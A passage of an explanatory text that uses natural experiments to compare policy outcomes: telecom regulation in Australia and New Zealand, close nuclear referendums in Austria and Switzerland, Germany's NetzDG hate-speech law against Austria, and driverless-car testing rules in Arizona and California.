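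The chapter *Competition Law and Policy* reports the dominant view that light-handed regulation failed, but argues that the failure was avoidable. It considers the Commerce Act adequate and attributes the failure partly to an overreaction to the Privy Council's decision. *The Frontier of Telecommunications Deregulation* (Spiller and Cardilli, 1997) compares Australia, New Zealand, Chile and Guatemala and concludes that some regulation is necessary, because without it an incumbent can use its network to prolong its market power.

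Howell disagrees. She finds that each tightening of the rules coincided with weaker economic performance and less competition, and she attributes the changes mainly to politics. The timing alone can't show whether she is right, because governments may have tightened the rules in response to problems they could already see.

Australia's original arrangement did not last either. AUSTEL closed in 1997, after less than ten years. The ACCC took over its work on telecoms competition, and another agency took over its technical and consumer work. By 2002 both countries had special telecoms rules administered by their general competition authority. The remaining differences were mostly in the details, such as which parts of the network the incumbent had to share.

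Telstra, Australia's incumbent, also operated in New Zealand. It set up a business there in 1996, bought a local cable company in 1999 and bought Clear in 2001. From then on, it owned Telecom's main fixed-line rival. The strength of that rival probably depended partly on how Telstra was doing in Australia, so New Zealand's experience is a poor guide to how its market would have developed without Australia's policies.

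### Two national fibre networks

Both governments later decided to pay for fibre-optic lines to homes. *Competition and Regulation Policy in Antipodean Government-Funded UltraFast Fibre Broadband Markets* (Howell, 2012) attributes both decisions mainly to politics, particularly a fear of falling behind Asian trading partners such as Korea and Japan.

In 2009 Australia announced a national network, to be built by NBN Co, a new state-owned company that would sell only to retailers. NBN Co agreed to pay Telstra A$9 billion in a deal that covered Telstra's ducts, exchanges and copper lines, and to pay Optus A$800 million to move its cable customers to the new network. Optus had planned its cable network in the 1990s to compete with Telstra for local calls. Australia's early policy had helped to produce this second fixed network, and a later government paid to move customers off it.

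New Zealand divided the work into 33 areas and chose private partners. Telecom's network division, Chorus, won the work for most of the country on condition that it became a fully separate company, which it did on 30 November 2011. The table shows the plans and early progress that Howell reported in August 2012.

| | Australia | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|
| Population due to get fibre | 90–93% | About 75% |
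| Expected cost | Up to A$43 billion | NZ$3–3.5 billion |
| Premises fibre had reached | 18,200 (February 2012) | 76,311 (June 2012) |
| Customers connected | 5,500 | 1,233 |

The New Zealand cost is the government's estimate, and the government had committed up to NZ$1.35 billion toward it. Telecom expected a total of NZ$4–6 billion. Australia had about five times as many people but a budget roughly 12 times as large, even before converting currencies. Part of the gap comes from Australia's higher coverage target, since the most remote homes cost the most to connect.

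Howell warned in 2012 that the Australian plan carried high political risks. A new government took office in 2013 and dropped the plan to bring fibre to nearly every home. It used existing copper and cable lines for the last stretch to many homes, while New Zealand continued with fibre.

### Which differences go back to 1989–1991

The original choice about a regulator explains little of the later gap in fibre between Australia and New Zealand. Despite their different regulatory histories, both countries decided to fund national fibre networks within a few years of each other, and Australia then changed technology after an election. Coverage and cost mostly reflect these later decisions and geography.

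The separation of Chorus is harder to attribute to New Zealand's initial lack of a telecoms regulator. The Clear dispute plausibly led to discontent with Telecom, then to the new rules of 2001 and 2006, and finally to the operational separation of 2007. That separation gave New Zealand a distinct network division to contract with, whereas Telstra was still a single company and Australia created a new one. But the full split in 2011 was a condition of winning the fibre contract, and without that contract Telecom might well have kept its network. New Zealand could also have separated Telecom, perhaps sooner, if it had had a regulator from the start.

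The Kiwi Share was the part of the 1990 settlement that lasted best. Howell wrote in 2007 that its requirements for universal service and free local calls were the only parts of the light-handed regime that nobody had overturned. She also blames free calls for New Zealand's slow adoption of broadband, because dial-up cost so little to use. Free local calls predated the reforms, going back to the first telephone exchanges in the early 1880s, and politicians selling the network did not want to be the ones to take them away.

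## Two close votes on nuclear power: Austria and Switzerland

On 5 November 1978 Austrians voted on whether to start up a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, on the Danube west of Vienna. They rejected it by 1,606,777 votes to 1,576,709. On 18 February 1979 the Swiss voted on an initiative that would have made new nuclear plants much harder to build. It failed with 48.80% in favour. Austria has never generated nuclear power commercially, while Switzerland later opened two more reactors and still runs four. Both are small, rich Alpine countries that get much of their electricity from hydropower. The choice was closer to accidental in this pair than in the tram cities or the telephone markets.

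### Why near-ties help

A very close referendum is almost a natural experiment because minor events can decide it. By the totals in Surf Wiki's *1978 Austrian nuclear power referendum*, if 15,035 people, less than 0.5% of those who cast a valid vote, had switched from No to Yes, that would have been enough to start the Austrian plant. Bayer's study of the Austrian controversy, *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich*, reports that opinion polls had predicted a clear Yes.

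Public opinion is the most obvious confounder in a comparison of nuclear policies, but the results suggest that it was nearly the same in the two countries. The anti-nuclear side won 50.5% of the vote in Austria and 48.8% in Switzerland.

The Swiss initiative was further from passing than the popular vote suggests. An initiative to change the Swiss constitution needs a majority of the cantons (the Swiss states) as well as a majority of voters, and this one won only 9 of the 23 cantonal votes. If 22,724 people had switched from No to Yes, the initiative would have won a popular majority, but it would still have needed three more cantonal votes.

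The result was also closer to chance than the totals suggest. Menzi (2010), in *Spaltpilz Atomkraftwerke*, cites a survey taken just after the vote, in which about 15% of No voters thought they had voted against building nuclear plants, when they had actually helped to defeat a restriction on them. That is about 145,000 people, three times the margin. If they had all voted Yes, the initiative would have won about 56% of the vote. Some Yes voters may have made the opposite mistake, so the net effect was probably smaller. Menzi nevertheless calls the result an accidental No.

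The close results don't remove the other differences between Austria and Switzerland, though, because the comparison has only one vote from each country. Regression discontinuity studies of US referendums rely on the idea that, across hundreds of close votes, places that narrowly voted yes should resemble places that narrowly voted no. Austria's close result is more useful for thinking about Austria alone, since an Austria that had narrowly voted yes would have been almost the same country in November 1978.

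### Different questions and different starting points

Austrians voted on a single plant, which a conservative government had approved in 1968, while the Swiss voted on a procedure for licensing new plants. The Swiss initiative would have limited a new plant's licence to 25 years and required the consent of voters in the host commune, the neighbouring communes and every canton within 30 km. Consent meant a majority of all eligible voters, so abstaining would have counted as a No.

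Supporters of nuclear power feared that this would amount to a ban. But the 48.8% vote for the initiative is only a rough measure of anti-nuclear opinion. A Swiss voter could favour nuclear power and still want local people to have a say, or oppose it and dislike giving a few communes a veto. Some critics of nuclear power may also have rejected the initiative because they preferred a milder law that was on the way. In May 1979, according to the voting database Swissvotes, 68.9% approved that law, which required anyone proposing a new plant to show that the country needed it and deal with the question of its waste.

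The Austrian vote was partly about the government. Shortly before the vote, Bruno Kreisky, the Social Democratic chancellor, told journalists that he would not rule out resigning if he lost. The conservative People's Party had long supported nuclear power but now opposed starting Zwentendorf, arguing that safety questions remained open. A common explanation of the result is that conservatives who favoured nuclear power voted No to get rid of Kreisky.

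The anti-nuclear campaigner Heinz Stockinger disputes this in PLAGE's *„Kreisky-Effekt“ zugunsten des Nein*, citing a 1980 survey of 1,500 people. In that survey 52.5% still opposed the plant, but among those certain to vote in a new referendum 51.4% supported it. The pollsters thought many of the opponents who planned to abstain were Social Democrats who did not want to vote against their party. If so, Kreisky's remark may have helped the plant. Stockinger had an interest in this reading because it makes the No look like a genuine verdict on nuclear power. A survey taken two years later also can't establish how people behaved in 1978.

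Bayer puts more weight on the People's Party's failure to call on its pro-nuclear supporters to vote Yes. Many people in the party's strongholds did not vote. Turnout was 64%, compared with more than 90% in parliamentary elections of the period.

The estimate of the No vote's effect may not depend much on which of these explanations is right. Kreisky's remark about his own future had little to do with energy needs, so if it decided the vote, the outcome was closer to chance. A change of government would have been a bigger problem, because the new government's other policies would have been hard to separate from the effect of the vote. But Kreisky stayed in office, and in May 1979 his party had its best election result since the war.

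The most serious weakness of the comparison is that Switzerland already had nuclear power. *Society, Politics and Nuclear Energy in Switzerland* (Crettaz von Roten, 2013) reports that three reactors were running by 1971 and that construction of two more plants, Gösgen and Leibstadt, began in 1973 and 1974. Austria had one plant, which had never run. Much of the later difference between the two countries therefore comes from decisions made before either vote.

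The two cases were also linked. From 1971, people in Vorarlberg, Austria's westernmost state, protested against a Swiss plant planned at Rüthi, near the border, and up to 20,000 of them joined marches into Switzerland. In 1978, 84% of voters in the state rejected Zwentendorf. The chapter on Austria in Kirchhof's *Pathways into and out of Nuclear Power in Western Europe* (2020) attributes this partly to the earlier protests.

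Influence also ran in the other direction, from Austria to Switzerland. Eighteen days after the Austrian vote, the International Atomic Energy Agency held a meeting in Vienna on what had gone wrong for the pro-nuclear side. The 21 participants, four of them from Switzerland, discussed the coming Swiss vote, and a French official offered help with the campaign in French-speaking Switzerland. That help can't have achieved much, since every French-speaking canton except Valais backed the initiative. But if the meeting helped the pro-nuclear campaign elsewhere in Switzerland, Austria's No vote contributed to Switzerland's opposite choice.

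### How Austria's narrow No became a consensus

On 15 December 1978 the Austrian parliament unanimously banned the use of nuclear fission to produce energy. According to Kirchhof's volume, only a two-thirds majority and another referendum could change the law. In Bayer's account, these seem more like conditions the parties set for themselves than legal requirements.

At first the ban looked temporary. The plant's owner mothballed it instead of dismantling it, and in 1980 trade unions led a petition to start it. The petition did comparatively well, while a rival anti-nuclear petition fell short of expectations. The owner also sued for about 7.2 billion schillings in compensation, arguing that the ban amounted to expropriation. The Constitutional Court upheld the ban in a ruling published by Jusline, an Austrian legal database.

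Bayer reports that opinion moved clearly in favour of nuclear power in the first half of the 1980s. The Social Democrats, by then under Chancellor Fred Sinowatz, tried to arrange a second referendum and released their members from party discipline so that conservatives could do the same. On 21 March 1985 their motion received 91 votes to 90, far short of the two-thirds majority it needed. The People's Party voted against it as a bloc, although its business wing wanted the plant. Bayer finds it plausible that leading conservatives feared an agreement would look like a Social Democratic victory.

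If a simple majority had been enough, those 91 votes would have led to a second referendum, and with the polls in favour, Zwentendorf might well have started operating. This is uncertain, because some members might have voted differently if their votes had been decisive. The vote is still the best evidence of path dependence in the Austrian case. The 1978 decision led to a rule that reversing it required more than a simple majority, and that rule kept the decision in place when public opinion probably would not have.

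The owners gave up that same month. According to *after the referendum*, a page on the plant's website, the shareholders agreed on a "secret liquidation", and the project cost 14 billion schillings (€1.02 billion) in total. The company sold the fuel and other parts, and its trained staff found other jobs in the energy industry, some in German nuclear power.

The Chernobyl disaster followed 13 months later. Within days of its scale becoming known, Sinowatz, both leading candidates for the Austrian presidency, and the mayor of Vienna declared that Zwentendorf was finished for good. Kirchhof's volume dates Austria's final No to 1985, before the accident, whereas Bayer dates the end of the controversy to 1986. Both dates can be right, since the shareholders abandoned the plant in 1985 but the main parties agreed to oppose nuclear power only after Chernobyl.

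Müller's *Austria* describes this history as a "party competition accident" that became "state doctrine". In this account, parties changed their positions to follow public opinion and gave up policies they wanted in return for votes or office. Both main parties had supported Zwentendorf, but the plant failed because neither would take responsibility for it alone. After Chernobyl, neither could gain by defending nuclear power, so they competed over who was better at fighting it abroad, particularly at plants near the Austrian border. Müller, Thurner and Schulze's *Conclusion* finds a similar flexibility across Western Europe, where mainstream parties changed their nuclear policies when government office was at stake.

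In 1999 parliament put the ban into the constitution. *Bundesverfassungsgesetz für ein atomfreies Österreich* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 1999) prohibits building nuclear power plants and starting up existing ones, which can only apply to Zwentendorf. By then the position had become part of Austria's foreign policy. According to The Local's *Why is Austria so anti nuclear power?* (2021), Chancellor Sebastian Kurz tried unsuccessfully in 2020 to persuade the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia to give up their reactors.

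Today's consensus is therefore poor evidence of what Austrians believed in 1978. Almost half of the voters wanted to start the plant, and for several years afterwards the government looked for a way to do so. Someone who saw only the constitution and the speeches might assume that the referendum merely recorded a firm, long-standing opposition to nuclear power.

### How Switzerland kept voting

Swiss voters did not settle the question in 1979. The table lists the main national votes on restricting nuclear power since then.

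| Vote | Proposal | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| February 1979 | Local consent for new plants | 48.8% |
| May 1979 | Proof of need for new plants | 68.9% |
| September 1984 | No new plants | About 45% |
| September 1990 | Phase-out | 47.1% |
| September 1990 | Ten-year moratorium on new plants | 54.5% |
| May 2003 | Phase-out | 33.7% |
| May 2003 | Longer moratorium | 41.6% |
| November 2016 | Fixed closing dates for existing plants | 45.8% |
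| May 2017 | Energy law with a ban on new plants | 58.2% |

Gösgen opened in 1979 and Leibstadt in 1984, but no Swiss plant has opened since. The next was planned for Kaiseraugst, near Basel, where protesters had occupied the site for eleven weeks in 1975. Parliament authorised construction in 1985, but the developers abandoned the project in 1988. Electricity companies bought shares in French nuclear plants instead. Local opposition thus stopped Kaiseraugst without the legal veto that the 1979 initiative would have created. A Yes vote in 1979 might have changed less than either side expected, at least for plants not yet under construction.

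Votes changed more than opinion did. Crettaz von Roten reports that in a survey after the 2003 vote, even most people who had rejected the two anti-nuclear proposals said they opposed new plants. Many voters seem to have wanted to keep the existing reactors and build no more. The government adopted roughly this policy after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and the 2017 law followed it. Voters had rejected fixed closing dates six months earlier, so the existing plants could keep running, though one of them, Mühleberg, shut in 2019.

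Switzerland's ban on new plants may not last ten years. Swissinfo's *Swiss parliament reopens door to nuclear power* (2026) reports that on 18 June 2026 parliament backed a government proposal to lift it. The energy minister, Albert Rösti, argued for keeping the nuclear option open to secure the country's long-term supply. The proposal is a response to "Stop the Blackout", an initiative from politicians on the right and in business. Opponents of the proposal collected 131,793 signatures to force a popular vote, which will take place on 28 February 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power in February 2027*.

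Even if Switzerland lifts its ban, new nuclear plants may not be built. *Abstimmung am 28. Februar 2027* (2026), published by the opponents' campaign Nein zu neuen AKW, quotes the head of production at the utility BKW, who said that new nuclear plants in Switzerland were not realistic under today's conditions. The same executive expected the cost to be towards the top of a range of 10 to 40 billion francs. The campaign chose quotations that support its case, but a utility that wanted to build a plant would have little reason to understate its prospects.

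Austria's decision became more secure over time, while Switzerland's stayed open. The two results alone can't explain this, because the political systems also differed. Swiss citizens can force a national vote by collecting enough signatures, whereas in Austria a second referendum depended on parliament. A narrow Swiss Yes in 1979 might have faced as many challenges as the narrow No did. Switzerland's working reactors also gave both supporters and opponents of nuclear power a reason to keep campaigning long after Austria had nothing left to close.

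By 2017, 38 years after the Swiss had chosen differently from the Austrians, both countries had banned new nuclear plants. Their rules were now almost the same, except that Austria's ban had stronger constitutional protection, but Switzerland still had its reactors.

### Electricity, imports and emissions

*Conceptualizing energy transitions in Austria and Switzerland* (Borek, 2018) treats the two countries as most similar cases and asks why their electricity supplies diverged. At that time, nuclear power provided about 40% of Switzerland's electricity and wind 0.2%, while wind provided nearly 10% of Austria's. *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants* (Le News, 2026) reports that the nuclear share of Swiss generation has fallen to just under 30% since the Mühleberg plant closed.

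The votes can have caused only part of this gap. Zwentendorf had a planned capacity of 700 megawatts. If it had run 80% of the time, it would have produced about 4.9 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, more than a tenth of Austria's electricity consumption around 1980 but a much smaller share today. A Yes vote would have given Austria one reactor, and perhaps more later, but not a nuclear industry the size of Switzerland's. Work on a second Austrian plant, at St. Pantaleon, had stopped before the referendum.

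Borek suggests that Switzerland's past investments locked it in and reduced its need for other sources. This is plausible, since a country with enough nuclear and hydropower has little reason to subsidise wind. But Austria, unlike Switzerland, joined the European Union in 1995 and had to follow its renewable energy policies. Borek considers the two countries' terrain similar for both wind power and hydropower, yet most of Austria's turbines stand on the open plains in the east, and Switzerland has no comparable plains.

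Switzerland has nuclear power but is not self-sufficient in electricity. In the winter of 2025–26 it needed net imports of about 6.8 TWh, roughly a fifth of its winter consumption, because its rivers carry less water and its solar panels produce less in the cold months. Austria has also been a net importer in most years since 2001. Its ban covers only plants on its own soil, so some of the power it buys comes from its neighbours' reactors. The Swiss winter total is not comparable with Austria's annual totals, and both countries constantly trade electricity because of price differences, so imports are weak evidence of which choice was better for security of supply.

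An upper limit on the emissions effect is easier to estimate. In 1987 Austria opened a power station at Dürnrohr, a few kilometres from Zwentendorf, that burned coal until 2019. Coal power emits about 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. If coal had replaced all of Zwentendorf's expected output, the No vote would have added about 4.4 million tonnes a year, or between 5% and 6% of Austria's total greenhouse gas emissions in 1990. The true figure is probably lower, since hydropower, gas and imports filled part of the gap. Comparing today's Austrian and Swiss power stations would be misleading, because Switzerland had almost no coal power to begin with.

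### Checks from Sweden and Denmark

If Austria's No lasted because the country had no working reactors, decisions against nuclear power should be harder to carry out where reactors are already running. Sweden fits this prediction. It held a referendum in March 1980, partly inspired by Austria's. About 40% voted to phase out nuclear power immediately, but the winning proposal was to keep it for now and phase it out in the distant future. Parliament later set a deadline of 2010, but when that year came it decided to allow replacement reactors instead, and six of Sweden's twelve reactors still run. The chapter on Sweden in Kirchhof's volume describes the 1980 vote as the referendum that preserved nuclear power.

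Denmark had research reactors but no nuclear power stations. In 1974, during the oil crisis, its government postponed a decision on whether to build them so that the public could debate it, and paid for part of the debate. It postponed the decision again in 1976 because the governing Social Democrats were divided and public opinion had turned against nuclear power. In 1985 parliament ruled out nuclear power. Denmark has still not built any nuclear power stations, although its government announced in 2025 that it would study newer types of reactor.

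The Danish decision has lasted about as long as Austria's, although Denmark held no referendum and has no constitutional ban. How Austria decided may therefore have mattered less than the fact that no plant ever ran there. Because of its delays, Denmark also had no finished power station to write off, so it avoided the expense that Austria incurred.

Italy does not fit the pattern, because it had working reactors when it held a referendum in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, and still gave up nuclear power. If Austria had started Zwentendorf in 1978, it might have done the same. Those 30,068 votes would then have changed Austria's electricity supply by about a decade of output from one reactor, and the country might have ended up with much the same consensus against nuclear power.

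## Deleting unlawful posts: Germany and Austria

In 2017 Germany passed a law that required large social networks to delete unlawful posts quickly. Austrians speak the same language and used the same networks, but Austria had no such law until 2021. Unlike in the tram, telephone and nuclear comparisons, researchers had tens of thousands of posts from each country, so they could calculate a difference-in-differences and judge whether it might be due to chance.

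### What the German law required

The Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) set deadlines for removing posts that already broke the criminal code, such as incitement to hatred and insults, but made no new kind of speech illegal. According to a summary by the think tank ITIF, *Germany's Content Moderation Regulation* (2025), the act covers 22 categories of offence.

The Bundestag's *Act improving law enforcement on social networks* (2017) applied these duties to commercial networks with at least two million registered users in Germany, but not to news sites or private messaging. After a complaint, a network had 24 hours to remove or block "manifestly unlawful" content, and normally seven days for other unlawful content. It could take longer if the content's lawfulness depended on facts, such as whether a claim was false. Any network that received more than 100 complaints a year had to publish a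 report every six months on how many it received, how many led to removal and how long removal took.

Companies faced fines of up to €50 million, according to the Library of Congress (2017). The fines were mainly for faulty procedures, and officials who wanted to base a fine on a particular post first needed a court to rule that the post was unlawful. There was no fine for deleting lawful posts, so critics expected networks to delete whenever they were unsure. Fines were rare, and by September 2021 only one had become final, for €5 million against Facebook over an incorrect report. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports that Telegram received fines totalling €5.125 million in 2022 for lacking reporting channels and a legal agent in Germany.

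The act came into force on 1 October 2017, but networks had three months to set up their complaint procedures.

### German and Austrian tweets

*Combating Online Hate Speech* (Andres and Slivko, 2021) compared two groups of Twitter users who followed far-right parties, because hate speech was more common among such users. The treated group was 602 followers of the Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) who lived in Germany. The comparison group was 735 followers of Austria's Freiheitliche Partei (FPÖ) who lived outside Germany, mostly in Austria. The two groups posted about 2.3 million tweets between July 2016 and June 2019, and the study kept the roughly 160,000 that contained words connected with migration or religion.

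Google's Perspective software scored each tweet from 0 to 100 on six scales, including one for "identity attacks", or hateful comments about people because of who they are. The table shows how the average scores changed after the law took effect in January 2018. The last column gives the study's own estimate, based on the same users over time and adjusted for the month, the age of the account, election days and terrorist attacks.

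| Scale | Change in Germany | Change in comparison group | Simple difference | Study's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe toxicity | −4.7 | −0.1 | −4.6 | −1.9 |
| Toxicity | −3.4 | +2.5 | −5.9 | −2.2 |
| Threats | −2.8 | −1.1 | −1.7 | −0.8 |
| Identity attacks | −2.5 | +5.8 | −8.3 | −2.6 |
| Profanity | −0.6 | +2.7 | −3.3 | −1.3 |
| Insults | −1.1 | +4.6 | −5.7 | −2.2 |

All the estimates except the one for threats are statistically significant, and they amount to about 5–6% of the average score. They are much smaller than the simple differences, partly because only about half of the users posted on these topics both before and after the law. The number of tweets scoring above 80 for identity attacks fell by about 11%, or roughly one fewer per user every three months.

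Andres and Slivko tested the parallel trends assumption in several ways. The two groups had followed similar trends in the quarters before the law. When they pretended the law had started a year earlier, the effect disappeared. Tweets on other topics hardly changed.

These checks can't rule out the effect of another event at the same time as the law. For identity attacks, profanity and insults, most of the simple difference came from rising scores in the comparison group, not falling scores in Germany. Crediting the law therefore requires assuming that German tweets would have become more hateful too without it. But the AfD entered the German parliament in opposition in autumn 2017, while the FPÖ joined Austria's government that December, two weeks before the German deadlines took effect. Followers of a governing party may write differently from followers of an opposition party, and adjusting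 for election days doesn't remove that difference.

### People and places within Germany

One way around this problem is to leave Austria out. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) compares users whom the law should have affected strongly with other users, using German-language tweets from 2016 to 2019 that contained the word "Flüchtling" (refugee).

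One version of the analysis treats the quarter of users with the most toxic tweets before the law as the strongly affected group. Their toxicity fell by 19% of the average score, relative to other users. This figure is probably too high, because some people would have been in the top quarter only because they happened to write unusually nasty tweets in that period, and their scores would have fallen afterwards even without the law. Similar trends before the law don't rule this out, because the researchers used that whole period to select the group.

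The other version compared AfD followers with everyone else. It doesn't have this problem, because whether someone follows a party doesn't depend on a few bad tweets. It found a fall of 5%, which is close to the Austrian result and makes an effect of about this size more believable. The effect was not perfectly steady, as toxicity among AfD followers jumped in early 2019. The researchers attribute the jump to the trial of a refugee for the rape and murder of a 14-year-old girl.

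Jiménez Durán and colleagues also studied 10,080 anti-refugee incidents, mostly damage to refugee homes, across 4,466 municipalities. They measured each municipality's exposure to online hate by its AfD Facebook followers per head. After the law, incidents fell by about 1% for each standard deviation of exposure (a typical gap between municipalities). A general calming of right-wing areas can't easily explain this, because incidents rose in places with more AfD voters when the study accounted for Facebook followers.

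Attacks by groups fell twice as much as attacks by individuals, which suggests that the law made attacks harder to organise. However, the researchers could count the attackers in only 9% of incidents. Surveys showed no improvement in social media users' attitudes to refugees.

Comparing municipalities shows only that incidents fell more in some places than in others. To estimate the national effect, the study built a synthetic control from 21 other countries, including Austria, and found about 250 fewer violent hate crimes a year in Germany. This evidence is weaker than the municipal comparison because countries record hate crime differently and Lithuania made up 55% of the synthetic Germany, although the result was similar without Lithuania.

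The civil society groups interviewed for Griffin's *New School Speech Regulation and Online Hate* (2021) thought NetzDG had done little to reduce hate speech or make it less visible. Their view is compatible with the finding that average toxicity fell by 5%, since few people would notice a change that small.

### What crossed the border

Austrians read German tweets, and people who see less hate online may write less of it themselves, so deleting posts in Germany may also have reduced hate in Austrian tweets. Andres and Slivko removed users who followed parties in both countries, and their results did not change. That is reassuring, but tweets also reach people who don't follow the account that posted them.

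A German complaint could also lead to a post being removed for Austrian readers. Jiménez Durán and colleagues explain that networks typically checked a reported post against their own rules first and could delete it worldwide if it broke them. If it didn't, they checked it against German criminal law and, if it was unlawful, blocked it only in Germany. The worldwide deletions are a milder version of a company applying one rule everywhere, and they would make the measured effect too small. The treatment still differed between the two countries, because Twitter offered the NetzDG complaint option only to users with German internet addresses.

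The measured effect would be too large if hateful users had moved to other platforms. Telegram did not come under NetzDG until 2021. In the Twitter sample, 20% of German users stopped posting about migration and religion after the law, compared with 24% of the comparison group, so there is no sign that the law drove users away. But people could have stayed on Twitter and posted their worst messages on Telegram. Human x AI Europe's *Germany's NetzDG* (2026) cites a study from Chapman University in which Telegram users were much more likely than users of moderated platforms to support the AfD. The study's explanation is displacement, but AfD supporters may have preferred Telegram anyway.

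### Did lawful posts disappear?

A fall in hatefulness may not mean a fall in unlawful speech, because lawful posts can also add to measured hatefulness. "I don't like refugees" is a lawful opinion, but it scores 41 out of 100 on Perspective's toxicity scale.

Andres and Slivko think most of the effect came from users censoring themselves. The typical user's median tweet became milder, whereas deletions should mainly have affected the most extreme tweets. Twitter's removals under NetzDG also didn't start to rise until 2019. They can't rule out deletion, because their data excludes any tweets deleted before they downloaded it in May 2020. But if they are right, much of the measured improvement came from people toning down tweets that were probably already lawful, which the law was not meant to do, even if many people would welcome it.

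The most striking figures on over-removal come from *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024), a report by The Future of Free Speech, a think tank that campaigns for free speech. Researchers collected almost 1.3 million comments from 60 large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in Germany, France and Sweden in mid-2023, and legal experts assessed those that disappeared within two weeks. In Germany, 99.7% of the deleted Facebook comments and 98.9% of the deleted YouTube comments were lawful, higher shares than in France or Sweden.

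The study suggests that NetzDG may be the reason, but its data can't show this. The researchers did not know whether the network, the page's owner or the comment's author had deleted a comment, and some of the deleted comments were spam. The share of deletions that were lawful is also a poor measure, because it rises if people post fewer unlawful comments. A better one is the share of all comments that were both lawful and deleted, which the study's figures make it possible to calculate:

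| | Germany | France | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| YouTube | 11.3% | 6.3% | 3.9% |

Germany had the most deletions of lawful comments on YouTube but not on Facebook, although NetzDG applied to both. Without figures from before 2018, it is impossible to tell whether the law changed either number.

Complaint figures suggest that networks did not delete reported posts indiscriminately. According to Human x AI Europe, an early evaluation by the research institute CEPS found removal rates of 21.2% for Facebook and 10.8% for Twitter, but these figures exclude posts that networks deleted under their own rules without a NetzDG complaint. The University of Mannheim's *Data-driven Analysis of Hate Speech on German Twitter* notes that the German government's September 2020 evaluation lacked the data to judge whether networks were making the right decisions. Networks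 may therefore have removed too many posts, but this has not been measured.

### How EU law replaced both national laws

Austria stopped being a clean comparison when it adopted its Communication Platforms Act in December 2020. The act required platforms to handle complaints and publish reports, with fines of up to €10 million. Google, Meta and TikTok, which run their European services from Ireland, argued that Austria had no right to impose it on them. Under the EU's e-Commerce Directive of 2000, an online service is regulated mainly by the country where it is established.

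The Court of Justice of the European Union agreed on 9 November 2023. Its *Combating illegal content on the Internet* (2023) explains that a country may take measures against a particular foreign service in specific cases but may not impose general duties on a whole category of services. Baker McKenzie's *CJEU curtails EU member states regulatory powers over online services* concludes that the ruling also made many other national platform laws inapplicable to companies based in Ireland. Lawyers had raised the same objection to NetzDG when it was still a draft.

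By then the EU was replacing the national laws with its Digital Services Act (DSA), which applied to the largest platforms from August 2023 and to the rest from 17 February 2024. The main duties under NetzDG had lasted about six years, and those under Austria's law about three.

The DSA keeps much of NetzDG, including the requirements for complaint channels and public reports, but not the 24-hour deadline. Member states still define what is illegal, according to HateAid (2025), a German group that supports victims of online abuse. HateAid reported 231 illegal posts to platforms between April 2024 and March 2025 and found that many stayed up too long or were never removed. Because this test began after the change, it can't show whether dropping the deadline slowed removal. Enforcement became tougher in at least one respect, the size of fines. In December 2025 the European Commission fined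 X, formerly Twitter, €120 million under the DSA, more than twice NetzDG's maximum.

Unlike New Zealand's policy, which the country's own government replaced, Germany's rule disappeared as a national law partly because a version of it spread to the whole EU. This also ended the natural experiment, because Germany and Austria are now under the same law and comparing them cannot show what NetzDG would have done over 20 years.

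### Section 230 and the e-Commerce Directive

Older rules on who is liable for users' posts have lasted much longer. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally prevents people from suing an online service as the publisher of what its users write, even if the service ignored a complaint. It also protects services that remove posts in good faith. A Techdirt article defending the law argues that it makes both posting and moderating easier. The EU's directive protected hosts only if they did not know about the unlawful content or removed it promptly after finding out. Congress added an exception for sex trafficking in 2018 but kept the core of Section 230, and the DSA kept the directive's rule for hosts.

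The legal scholar Anupam Chander argued in *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (2014) that such differences helped American internet companies dominate. In the 1990s, US courts and legislators limited companies' liability for users' posts and copyright infringements, and left privacy largely unregulated. Start-ups could therefore build services around users' content without checking all of it first. Companies in Europe and Asia faced stricter rules and greater legal risk. This is plausible because a few lawsuits can ruin a small company.

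It is much harder to show that the law was decisive. Silicon Valley already had chip makers, engineers and venture capital, and Amazon, eBay and Yahoo started before Section 230 passed. American start-ups also had a huge home market with one language, while European companies had to expand country by country. Any of these advantages could have produced the same result.

Copyright is a slightly better test because Section 230 does not cover it. Since 1998, US law has protected hosts from copyright claims only if they remove infringing material after a complaint, much as the EU directive did for unlawful content in general. YouTube grew under that rule, and copyright was its main legal threat. A large platform could evidently succeed without complete immunity, though the EU's other rules may still have done harm.

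## Testing driverless cars: Arizona and California

In the mid-2010s, Arizona and California made opposite choices about testing driverless cars on public roads. California required permits and reports, while Arizona advertised that it required no special permits. A company can truck its test cars from San Francisco to Phoenix by the next day, whereas a social network could hardly leave Germany to escape NetzDG. Such moves, and the states' different ways of recording crashes, make it hard to work out what either state's rules achieved.

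### Two sets of rules

California's testing rules took effect in 2014 and required companies to get a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Insurance Journal reported in March 2018 that companies also had to register every automated car, log each time a human driver took over from the software, and file a detailed report of every crash, however minor. The state published the crash reports and each company's yearly count of takeovers, known as *disengagements*.

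Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, signed an executive order in August 2015 to support testing. According to DeArman's *The Wild, Wild West*, the order required the car's operator to have the developer's authorisation, hold a driving licence and be able to take control, and it required the owner to show proof of financial responsibility. Companies did not have to report crashes or disengagements.

In December 2016 Uber began a pilot in San Francisco without a testing permit, arguing that it didn't need one because a person supervised each car. One of the cars ran a red light, and the DMV revoked the registrations of all 16. Uber sent them to Arizona. Ducey announced, "California may not want you, but we do." The Arizona Department of Transportation's *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) presented the lack of special permits as part of the state's appeal.

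By March 2018, according to Insurance Journal, Arizona had more than 600 autonomous test vehicles and California about 365.

Neither state chose its rules at random. Governor Ducey designed Arizona's policy to attract companies, and city officials in the Phoenix area followed his lead. Anything else the governor or these officials did to attract technology firms confounds the comparison with California.

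### Counting the same cars twice

The counts of 600 and 365 may overstate how much Arizona's rules increased testing, because difference-in-differences double-counts any cars that moved between the states, like the firms that left City A in the delivery robot example. If 100 test cars leave California for Arizona, the gap between the states changes by 200, although the total stays the same.

A gap of 200 could also arise in other ways, as the table shows.

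| What happened | Arizona | California | Change in gap | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
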